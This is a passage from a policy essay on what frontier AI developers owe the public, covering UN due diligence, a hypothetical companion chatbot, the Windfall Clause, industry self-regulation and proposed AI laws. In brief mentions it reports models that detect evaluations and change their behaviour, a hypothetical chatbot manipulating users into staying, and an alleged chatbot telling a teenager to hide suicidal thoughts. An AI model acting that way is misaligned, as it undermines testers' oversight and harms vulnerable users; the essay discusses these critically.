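In the UN's version, avoiding harm takes more than leaving people alone. It begins with human rights due diligence, a continuing search for ways a business might harm people. A company should consult those it may affect or, if that is impossible, independent experts. It should then make someone responsible for acting on what it finds, check whether the changes worked and be ready to explain them publicly. It should repeat the assessment before launching a product and at intervals afterwards. The search must cover risks to people as well as risks to the company, so a developer could not stop after assessing its own legal risk.

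It also covers all internationally recognised human rights, whereas frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. That supports the frameworks' focus on biological weapons, but it does not permit a developer to ignore a model that discriminates against job applicants. The principles also treat some failures to act as part of a company's conduct, such as leaving a chatbot running when the developer knows it gives dangerous medical advice.

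A company that has caused or contributed to harm must also help to put it right. The United Nations' list of possible remedies includes apologies, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. Good works elsewhere do not make up for a failure to respect rights. A developer that promised the White House in 2023 to support cancer research could not use that support to offset injuries its chatbot caused.

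Companies must also answer to some extent for their customers. Suppose a letting agency uses AI to reject tenants because of their ethnicity. If the developer sold the agency a scoring tool with that bias built in, it has at least contributed to the harm, and it must cease contributing and help provide a remedy. If the agency built the tool itself on the developer's general-purpose model, the harm is only linked to the developer's product. The developer need not compensate the tenants in that case, but it should use whatever influence it has over the agency to try to stop the discrimination and, if that fails, consider ending the contract.

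A developer that runs its model on its own servers has plenty of influence over how customers use it, because it can warn them or close their accounts. Once a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, it has almost no influence, so it would have to look harder for potential harm before release. *The Ethical Investor* is more lenient, because its definition of social injury excludes merely doing business with companies that cause such injury.

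Even so, the book does not treat a clean record as the goal. One co-author wrote in a letter, printed in The Harvard Crimson as *The Ethical Investor*, that people meet their responsibilities by finding effective ways to reduce the harm they do, and that trying to avoid "contamination" is futile. The book treats selling a company's shares as a last resort, after attempts to change its behaviour have failed. Similarly, an AI company that drops an abusive customer at once may only send that customer to a less careful supplier.

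### A companion chatbot for adults

Suppose a company sells Wren, a chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them as a friend or a lover. It costs $20 a month, is open only to adults, and allows sexual conversation. There is probably a market for it. In a survey of 1,012 American adults that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, nearly one in three said they had been in an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure seems high, and a counselling business ran the survey, but even a tenth of that share would be millions of people.

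The worst harm Wren could do to a user would be to encourage someone who is thinking of suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* reports their allegation that ChatGPT told him how to hide his suicidal thoughts from his mother. The court has to decide whether that is true, but no company selling a companion can now claim the danger is unforeseeable. Wren's maker would have to test for this danger before launch, direct users in crisis to human help, and keep checking that this worked.

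Dependence is harder to judge. A user might talk to Wren for four hours every evening and gradually stop seeing friends. Mundheim's factory example suggests that the company is responsible for the loneliness it adds, but not for the loneliness its customers already had. To tell the two apart, the company could offer Wren to half of a group of volunteers, make the other half wait three months, and compare how often each half saw other people. Without such a comparison, the company could not tell whether it was doing harm.

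Other people can suffer too. Children may get past the age check, and the investor Mark Cuban, who criticized OpenAI's plan, doubted that the company could keep them out. A user might give Wren an ex-girlfriend's messages and have it imitate her, or Wren might agree with a jealous man that his wife deserves to be followed. Wren's maker would have to look for these cases as well, because the wife and the ex-girlfriend never subscribed. A husband may also be miserable because his wife prefers talking to Wren, but few people would say that the company had wronged him.

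A user's consent changes the judgment only if the user understands the risk and alone bears it. Cuban also wrote that nobody yet knows how addictive language models can be. Adults can accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in drug trials do, but only if the company tells them it is unknown and shares what its own tests have found. Consent given on the first evening may mean little after a year of dependence, so leaving should be easy. If Wren begged users not to cancel and claimed it would suffer without them, the company would probably break even Friedman's rule against deception.

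The standard therefore forbids selling Wren to children, deceiving users about what it is, and keeping a feature that the company knows is making users suicidal. It allows the company to sell Wren for profit, including its sexual conversation, even if many people dislike the idea. It does not require Wren to make anyone less lonely, or the company to offer a cheaper version to isolated people who cannot afford the current one.

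No age check is perfect, and the standard does not specify how many children may get past the check before the company must stop selling. Detecting a crisis means scanning intimate conversations, which threatens the user's privacy, a human right. The sources also conflict over a fully informed user who becomes dependent and does not mind. The argument from freedom implies that the company should leave that user alone, but the definition of social injury in *The Ethical Investor* includes injury to consumers and makes no exception for those who agreed to the risk.

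### Whether "harm" is too vague

Such cases raise the objection that a duty to avoid harm gives little guidance if people cannot agree on what harm is, and that a company can then define the word to suit itself. Altman's post has this weakness. The Daily Beast noted that he did not explain what counts as harm to others or how OpenAI would recognise a user in crisis.

Mundheim raised the same problem in his review of *The Ethical Investor*. One of the book's hypothetical cases treats a legal but inflationary price rise as a possible social injury. He asked whether a cosmetics company would then be guilty too, because it diverts resources from necessities to frivolities. The book proposed consulting opinion within the university and finding a social injury only where that opinion was fairly clear. This avoids rash verdicts, but it makes harm depend on who is asked. Mundheim thought the law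 would provide a more objective boundary. The law helps less in AI, where most of the limits on the most serious risks are still voluntary.

The best reply is that human rights due diligence gives "harm" a more definite meaning. The United Nations ties harm to rights that governments have already written down, at least those in the International Bill of Human Rights and the International Labour Organization's core standards. Companies are to judge a harm's severity by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can undo it. On this approach, lead in a lipstick counts as a harm because it threatens buyers' health, but wasting resources on lipstick does not, because it infringes nobody's rights. The company plainly should address Wren's encouragement of a suicidal user and its imitation of the ex-girlfriend, but not the case of the unhappy husband.

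Due diligence does not settle every question. A company cannot tell from a list of rights whether four hours of conversation with a chatbot every evening damages someone's health. The list can only require the company to find out. The duty not to harm is therefore less simple than it first appeared, since much of it consists of research, consultation and judgment. Its core is still better defined than that of a duty to do good, because a company can know that it has failed a particular person.

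However, the company does most of the judging itself. The United Nations expects formal public reports from companies whose business carries a risk of severe harm, and notes that independent verification would make these reports more credible. But the principles leave enforcement largely to national law, so a company that publishes nothing may face no penalty.

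## The view that frontier developers owe more than avoiding harm

People who think frontier developers owe more than avoiding harm appeal to what these companies have promised, the help that only they can give, and dangers that do not appear in a record of past harm. Avoiding harm may still be all that anyone should ask of a company like Wren's maker, which sells one chatbot.

### Missions as promises

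OpenAI's 2018 Charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It adds that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being an obligation to put someone else's interests first. Anthropic describes its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both statements go beyond avoiding harm, since a developer that sold a safe model only to five hedge funds might hurt no one but could hardly claim to have benefited all of humanity.

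No law required the companies to choose such ambitious wording, but a promise can create a new duty. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine uses the example of a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by need not risk death to save the child, but lifeguards and firefighters have chosen work that demands more of them. The essay adds that duties people take on by promising are specific and leave them less discretion. On this view, a developer that asks recruits, investors and officials to trust it because of its mission has taken on duties more like a lifeguard's than a passer-by's.

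A lifeguard knows which beach to watch and when, but a mission to benefit humanity names no task, amount or date, so OpenAI could say that a free chatbot already fulfils it. The people with the best claim to have relied on the promise are a small group, such as donors who gave money to OpenAI when it was only a non-profit. A farmer who has never heard of the company did not rely on its promise. On this argument, a developer without such a mission would owe nothing, and one with a mission could rewrite it as far as its legal form allows.

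Still, a company that asks for trust because its mission is to benefit everyone cannot refuse to share its gains on the grounds that its only job is to make money for shareholders. Even Friedman allowed owners to choose a purpose other than profit.

### The Kew Gardens principle

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann proposed a basis for duty that does not depend on a promise. In *The Ethical Investor* they set four conditions for the Kew Gardens principle: someone is in serious trouble (need), the helper is close to the situation (proximity) and able to do something about it (capability), and nobody else is likely to act (last resort). They meant the principle for shareholders, so applying it to a developer goes further than they did. *Ethical Decision Making in Extreme Operating Environments* also extends it, using the same criteria to discuss how businesses responded to Hurricane Katrina, the Gaza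 conflict of 2012 and the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan in 2011.

Suppose that a developer discovers while testing a new model that it can break into a type of drug pump used by thousands of small hospitals. The need is serious because patients could die. The developer's office may be far from any of the hospitals, but the developer counts as close because it knows about the danger before anyone else does. It is also able to help, because a model that can find the flaw can probably help repair it. The manufacturer ought to fix its own pump, so the developer is the last resort only if the manufacturer has closed or ignores the warning. In that case, the principle clearly implies that the developer should help with the repair, even though it did not make the pump and nobody has used its model to attack one.

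The principle gives much less guidance on larger needs. A frontier developer could speed up research on malaria, but so could governments, drug companies and foundations. Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, argues that when states, charities and international bodies could also remedy an injustice, we need to establish both that a corporation bears some responsibility and when its turn to act comes. He takes into account any part the corporation played in causing the injustice. By that reasoning, a developer should act early against dangers that its own models create and could reasonably let others lead on malaria.

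Several developers may also be able to help with the same problem. If ten of them could each pay a tenth of the cost of a safeguard, each seems to owe a tenth. It is much less clear whether one of them owes the whole amount when the other nine refuse. The principle as Peat summarises it seems to demand the whole amount, "no matter how futile the effort may appear". This goes too far, since money a company spends on a futile effort cannot help anyone else.

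A principle of rescue therefore needs a limit on the amount. Dunfee (2006) proposes one in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes*, which concerns the AIDS catastrophe in sub-Saharan Africa. Under this rule, firms with a unique ability to help must contribute at least the largest of four sums: what they spent on social initiatives in the latest year, their five-year trend, their industry's average and the national average. If a developer spent $20 million last year, and the highest of the other three figures is the industry's average of $60 million, it owes at least $60 million. A firm in financial trouble may owe less. The rule answers the complaint that duties to help have no end, but it bases the amount on what companies already give, so a firm that has given little, in an industry that gives little, might owe very little however great the need.

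### Risks that nobody agreed to

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen by 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people. Most of those people have not agreed to bear this risk, and many have never used a chatbot.

Suppose a developer's model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that harms a million people. The expected toll is 100 victims a year, averaged over a very long time. A factory that poisoned 100 people every year would have the same expected toll, and no government would let it stay open. The developer, however, has a 99.9% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, so anyone who judges it only by outcomes will almost certainly conclude that it has met its duty.

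The company's financial incentives will not correct this. If each victim of the disaster were owed $1 million, compensation would total $1 trillion, more than a company worth $400 billion could pay. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $40 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $60 million a year would therefore be well worth its cost to the public, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true probability for any real model.

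Defenders of the harm-avoidance standard can reply that a sensible version already covers risk. The UN's due diligence standard, for example, requires companies to look for harms before they happen. This answers part of the argument well, since a company that declines the $60 million safeguard fails the defenders' standard too. But no safeguard removes all the danger, and the harm-avoidance standard does not specify what the company owes to people who must live with the remaining danger.

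Driving, like AI development, endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Most people accept this because pedestrians also ride in cars, vans bring them their food, and the law makes drivers carry insurance. Roughly the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. With a new AI model, the developer's shareholders and paying customers receive most of the immediate benefit, while a biological attack aided by the model could kill anyone. To justify the remaining risk in the same way, the developer has to offer the people who bear it some protection or a share of the gains. It might reply that everyone will eventually benefit from cheaper medicines. That may be true, but the justification then depends on the medicines actually reaching those people, and a duty to avoid harm does not require the company to make sure they do.

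This seems the strongest argument for further duties because it applies to every developer whose models create such a risk, whatever its mission, and identifies the people the company owes something to. It is weakest for a company whose models add no significant danger to what is already available.

### Harms that no single product causes

Suppose an insurer employs 200 people to handle claims. Over three years it buys models from three developers, combines them with its own software and cuts the department to 50. Every product works as advertised. Each developer can truthfully say that if it had refused to sell its model, the insurer would have used a rival's. No developer would find the 150 lost jobs by reviewing only its own product.

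*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if this spread through the whole economy. Workers displaced by earlier technologies later found new kinds of work, but AI that could do almost any task might leave many people unable to earn a living through no fault of their own. Poorer countries might no longer be able to develop by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the argument requires only a non-trivial chance. Amodei sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss despite Anthropic's efforts. He says the company helps customers find ways to do more with the staff they have, though he gives no figures for how many follow the advice.

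Dependence can build up in the same way. A trainee lawyer loses little by having a chatbot draft a contract, but if all trainees did so, the profession might eventually have few members who could spot the chatbot's mistakes. Power could also become concentrated without any single product being harmful. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that the shareholders of a few AI companies could gain disproportionate influence over society, perhaps for a long time. Amodei cites the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as times when companies captured the state or acted like states themselves, and he doubts that either governments or companies alone can safely control AI.

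The obvious reply is that new technology has always put some people out of work, and few people think the inventors of email owed compensation to postal workers. The insurer chose to cut its staff, and its customers wanted lower premiums. The original argument shows that somebody should help the 150 people, but not that it should be the developers.

Developers differ from the other contributors because they are few and stand to gain a great deal from the same change everywhere. Even so, most of the remedies Amodei lists are for governments. They include tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, wage insurance that pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and long-term income support, which taxes on "relevant companies" could finance. If most of the remedies do belong to governments, a developer's duty is fairly modest. It should publish what it knows about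 how customers use its models, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index, and it should not lobby against the taxes that would pay for the rest.

### What the further duties would be

One duty would be to publish safety research, because a company that keeps a safeguard to itself protects people only from its own models. For example, a developer that found a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers would share the method with its rivals. Some findings should stay private, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would also help attackers.

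Developers could also pay for safeguards that protect the public no matter which company built the dangerous model. They might help companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a virus, or fund repairs to free software that hospitals and banks rely on but nobody has the money to maintain. The imposed-risk argument supports this duty most directly, because the farmer who never uses a chatbot benefits from these safeguards too.

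The remaining duty is to share the gains, and the Windfall Clause is a detailed plan for doing so. O'Keefe and his colleagues wrote it at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, with OpenAI among their funders. A company that signed would promise by contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, with 1% of the world's total economic output as a rough threshold. The authors offer these brackets only as an illustration:

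| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. Each higher rate applies only to the profit above its threshold, so a company has no reason to keep its profits just below one. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

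In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, slightly under a tenth of its profit.

The promise costs a company little as long as such profits remain unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1% chance of reaching that level by 2060 and then owing the same sum every year forever. They put the cost in 2019 at about $649 million, compared with the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in a single year. Their figure takes 10% off for each year of delay, while the more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives nearly $1.1 billion. Either way, the cost rises quickly as a windfall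 becomes more likely, so a company becomes less willing to sign just as the promise starts to matter. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore urged companies to commit early.

The pledges of 2025 and 2026 have been less exact. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for a policy framework on job displacement, but he named no sum. He also said Anthropic had promised to absorb increases in electricity rates. This promise is closer to paying for damage the company causes than to sharing its gains, so the harm-avoidance standard might already require it.

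OpenAI's promise is much larger. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI's dangers. The reorganisation also removed the cap on investors' returns that O'Keefe and his colleagues had cited as a precedent for their clause. The foundation's shares let it benefit from the company's gains long before profits reach 1% of world output, but they do not oblige the company to give away more as its profits grow.

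### Objections and replies

Friedman's complaint about unelected executives applies more strongly to companies that take on wider duties, because they may pursue an idea of the good that the public would reject. Mundheim cites the managers of Dow Chemical, who appeared to have kept making napalm despite business considerations because they thought it morally and politically right. He adds that managers usually own only a small part of the company whose money they are spending. Knowledge at Wharton reports that some critics of corporate giving would have companies pay dividends and let shareholders choose their own causes.

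The best reply is that a developer can accept a duty to pay without claiming the right to choose who benefits. Under the Windfall Clause, the money would go to a separate distributor, which should be effective, politically legitimate and safe from improper influence. Publishing research gives a company even less control, since anyone can use the results. Dividends would not be a substitute, because they go to the owners rather than the people who bear the risk.

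A gift can also buy political protection, a subtler kind of overreach that is harder to answer. O'Keefe and his colleagues list this among the reasons for a company to sign, suggesting that governments may be less likely to tax signatories excessively or seize their assets. They also describe a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe and his colleagues say they support public solutions too, and point out that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, whereas job losses could occur anywhere. That is a good reason to want a fund that crosses borders, but a company that offered one in exchange for lower taxes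 would be replacing a decision that voters can change with one that they cannot.

Critics also object that people disagree about what is good. One person would spend a windfall on malaria nets, another on art museums, and a third would give it to the unemployed at home. This disagreement matters a great deal for a fund with $488 billion to spend each year, but much less for the other duties, because people who disagree about museums can still agree on preventing a man-made epidemic. A windfall fund could avoid part of the problem by giving people cash, though someone would still have to decide who receives it.

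The last objection is that these supposed duties are really generosity. O'Keefe and his colleagues lend it some support by calling the clause "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires. If so, a company that refuses to sign wrongs nobody. Once a company has signed, however, the clause is meant to bind it legally, so it would owe the money even if a recession or a new chief executive made it less generous.

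Whether a frontier developer that has made no promises owes more than avoiding harm depends on the duty in question. People who live beside a chemical plant can fairly demand that its owner install a warning siren, because the plant puts them in danger. They can ask the owner to build a library, but they have no right to one. Publishing safety research and paying for public safeguards are like installing the siren. Sharing profits is more like building the library, unless the company has promised to benefit everyone or no safeguard could make the danger small.

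## The view that only law makes a limit binding

A developer may accept that it has large obligations to the public and still fail to meet them. People who think only law makes a limit binding often welcome companies' promises, but they object that a company can drop a promise once it becomes expensive. In their view, a law also applies to companies that have changed their minds and to those that never promised anything.

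### Limits that a company can lift

Like the invented company Tarn, a developer writes its own limits, judges whether a model has reached them, and revises them when it sees fit. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may honestly conclude that its test was poor. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is honest or just convenient, and they have no power to block it.

Companies also choose how much restraint to attempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that he presents the company's own measures as experiments it does not promise to make permanent.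 He says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If a law made them all wait, none would lose its place by complying.

### Companies that never signed

Amodei now makes part of the case for law himself. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that he concluded only a mandate can ensure that every company complies.

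Some invented numbers show how much one company can matter. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and that nine of them adopt safeguards that cut their own chance to 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster falls from about 9.6% a year to about 1.9%. The nine have removed four-fifths of the danger without any law. But the tenth developer now accounts for more than half of the remaining danger, and the other nine cannot bring the total below 1% by making their own models safer.

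A national law has gaps too, since a US statute cannot make a developer in China test its models. To address this, Amodei would combine domestic rules with a ban on shipping chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocks on remote access from China to data centres, and better protection of model weights. These measures might slow a foreign developer, but they would not make it develop models more carefully.

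### Rules that nobody authorised

When a developer decides how much risk from its models is tolerable, it decides for people who have no say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tests the point more systematically. He rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six conditions that political theorists set for legitimate authority. The table compares his ratings for company pledges and frameworks with those for the European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules on medical devices that use AI.

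| Condition | What it requires | Company pledges | EU AI Act | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that the people affected could accept | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | An outside body that can see, question and penalise | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Outsiders who can correct or halt a system | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination | A way for affected people to contest decisions | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
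| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that works | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | A backup if one part breaks down | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

The accountability rating rests partly on Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy in May 2025. Observers thought the change weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. Rost credits the developers with investing more in safety than any law required, but asks whether good faith is enough to give a company authority over risks that other people bear.

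Rost made all the ratings himself, and he warns that another analyst might differ on the borderline ones. He also published them in April 2026, before the White House accord added outside audits. A deeper problem is that the pledges differ from the FDA's rules both in being voluntary and in covering far more capable systems. Rost thinks the voluntary design is at least as plausible a cause of the failures as the systems' capability, but six cases are too few to settle the question. If capability is the main cause, a law would run into some of the same problems, since an inspector who cannot understand a model gains little from a legal right to inspect it. The EU's ratings show that passing a law is only a start. By early 2025, three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the Act requires.

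### Pledges that keep the law away

A voluntary limit can be worse than ineffective if it persuades lawmakers that they need not act. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued that technology companies were embracing ethics as an easier alternative to regulation, which he called "ethics washing". He also described "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever set of principles suits it. He set conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including regular involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law.

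*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models why companies might restrain themselves to avoid a law, and how much. Companies first choose how far to cut pollution. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising to demand a law. If they organise, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Companies can therefore avoid a law by cutting pollution until the campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers.

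In a simplified version, a factory's smoke does $10 million of damage to its neighbours. A law would reduce this to $2 million, but the neighbours would have to spend $3 million campaigning for it. If the factory does nothing, they will campaign, because they gain $8 million for $3 million. If the factory first cuts the damage to $5 million, a law would gain them only another $3 million, which is what the campaign costs. They then have no reason to campaign, and the factory makes a smaller cut than the law would have required.

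The neighbours are no worse off, because a campaign would have left them with $2 million of damage and a $3 million bill. Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which such restraint leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of lobbying are included. Their model also implies that companies restrain themselves more when the threat is greater. If a campaign cost only $1 million, the factory would have to cut the damage to $3 million. Data on toxic releases in the United States were consistent with this prediction. Companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

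The result is less reassuring for AI, because the public often depends on a developer to learn what its model can do, whereas the factory's neighbours can smell the smoke. A developer that only wants to avoid a law therefore only has to address the dangers voters know about. People in other countries also bear some of the risk but cannot vote for the law.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

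The main evidence from another industry concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association began in 1989. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the industry's bad public image. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Nick Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, mentions the argument that the industry acted to head off "an avalanche of regulation". Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but for more than a decade no outsider had to certify that they did.

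In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with those of chemical companies outside the programme, allowing for each plant's size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Lenox later explained that one chemical company's bad behaviour hurts the whole industry's reputation, so each member is tempted to leave the cleaning up to the others. He said the programme may also attract the companies that most need a better image.

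That second reason also complicates the study. If dirtier companies were more likely to join, their slower progress might reflect the kind of company they were rather than any effect of the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, separates the two by using influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect how much its plants pollute. The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Total pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

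The industry disputed the criticism in 2002, saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Neither study of pollution covers the years in which outside certification was fully in place. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined accidents up to 2010 and found that membership reduced them by roughly two-thirds. That period includes years with and without certification, so the result cannot show what certification added. The contrast with pollution still makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms other people.

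This evidence suggests that AI companies will be fairly good at preventing failures that embarrass them or lose them customers, and worse at preventing harm that spreads unnoticed to strangers. The nuclear industry's institute did better than Responsible Care did at its start, but it had inspectors, private grades and an insurer that charged poor performers more.

### What developers ask of lawmakers

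Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose information, because Amodei thought the risks were not clear enough for precise rules. In June he called for binding rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the accompanying plan, which would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

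His November essay goes further and proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
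3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.
5. The government could block models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

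Amodei names no thresholds for the last principle and would let a qualified agency set them. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in the summer of 2026 that the heads of the three leading American developers had each proposed an existing body as a template for AI oversight. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, a federal agency could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, which the US securities industry funds to police its brokers under federal supervision. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI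 looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He wants a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

Only Amodei's version would satisfy people who think only law is enough. Hassabis's would begin as another voluntary arrangement, so a company could decline the review until the rules became binding. Altman's would work across borders, which the FAA cannot do, but Rost doubts that nuclear oversight can be adapted to AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a test that can reveal a dangerous ability in an AI model can never prove that the model has none.

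A company also gives up very little by publishing a proposal, so its lobbying is better evidence of what it wants. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever the essays propose. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, which relied on standards agreed between companies and gave government no specific role.

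### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the interests of the companies they are supposed to control. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He compares the proposed agency to the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicts long queues of models awaiting approval while China faces no such delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The analyst Holger Mueller suspects a market leader of wanting to "freeze the market" (quoted in Insurance Business, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). The suspicion is reasonable, since the rules that Amodei wants for everyone resemble the policies Anthropic already has.

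Amodei replies that his company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain size. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. For the largest developers, the cost looks manageable. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research and hires 50 people at $300,000 each to deal with regulators would add 1.5% to that budget. A start-up would be affected indirectly, for example if the model its product is built on were held up in the queue.

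Kahn responds to Sacks by comparing AI regulation to restaurant regulation. San Francisco has food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 places to eat. The comparison makes regulation look slightly better than it should, because a modest loan is enough to open a café, while almost nobody can afford to train a frontier model. But that cost, rather than regulation, would keep most competitors out. Sacks's objection is most useful as a reason to examine who writes the rules, and it applies at least as strongly to voluntary standards, which the companies write themselves.

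### Slow and poorly informed legislators

Amodei admits that legislation is slow, "often" for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. The greater worry is that lawmakers will write the wrong rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and get in the way of progress, since nobody yet understands the main risks well. He compares the first company frameworks to early versions of a product, which makers release to find out what is wrong with them. A 2024 law that specified a test might have required companies to keep using it long after models had outgrown it.

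Lawmakers can avoid this by setting the duty in the statute and letting an agency update the details, as Amodei suggests for his thresholds. Rost describes a more refined approach at the FDA, where the maker of a medical device that uses AI can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make later, and needs new approval only for other changes. An AI developer could revise its tests in the same way, within limits agreed with a regulator.

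Expert rules can still fail if companies follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Mowshowitz, who supports Amodei's principles, says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another "for real". He cannot see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Testing has a similar weakness. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can often detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Making tests compulsory would bring in companies that now refuse them, but it would not by itself make the tests good.

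### Governments that want fewer limits

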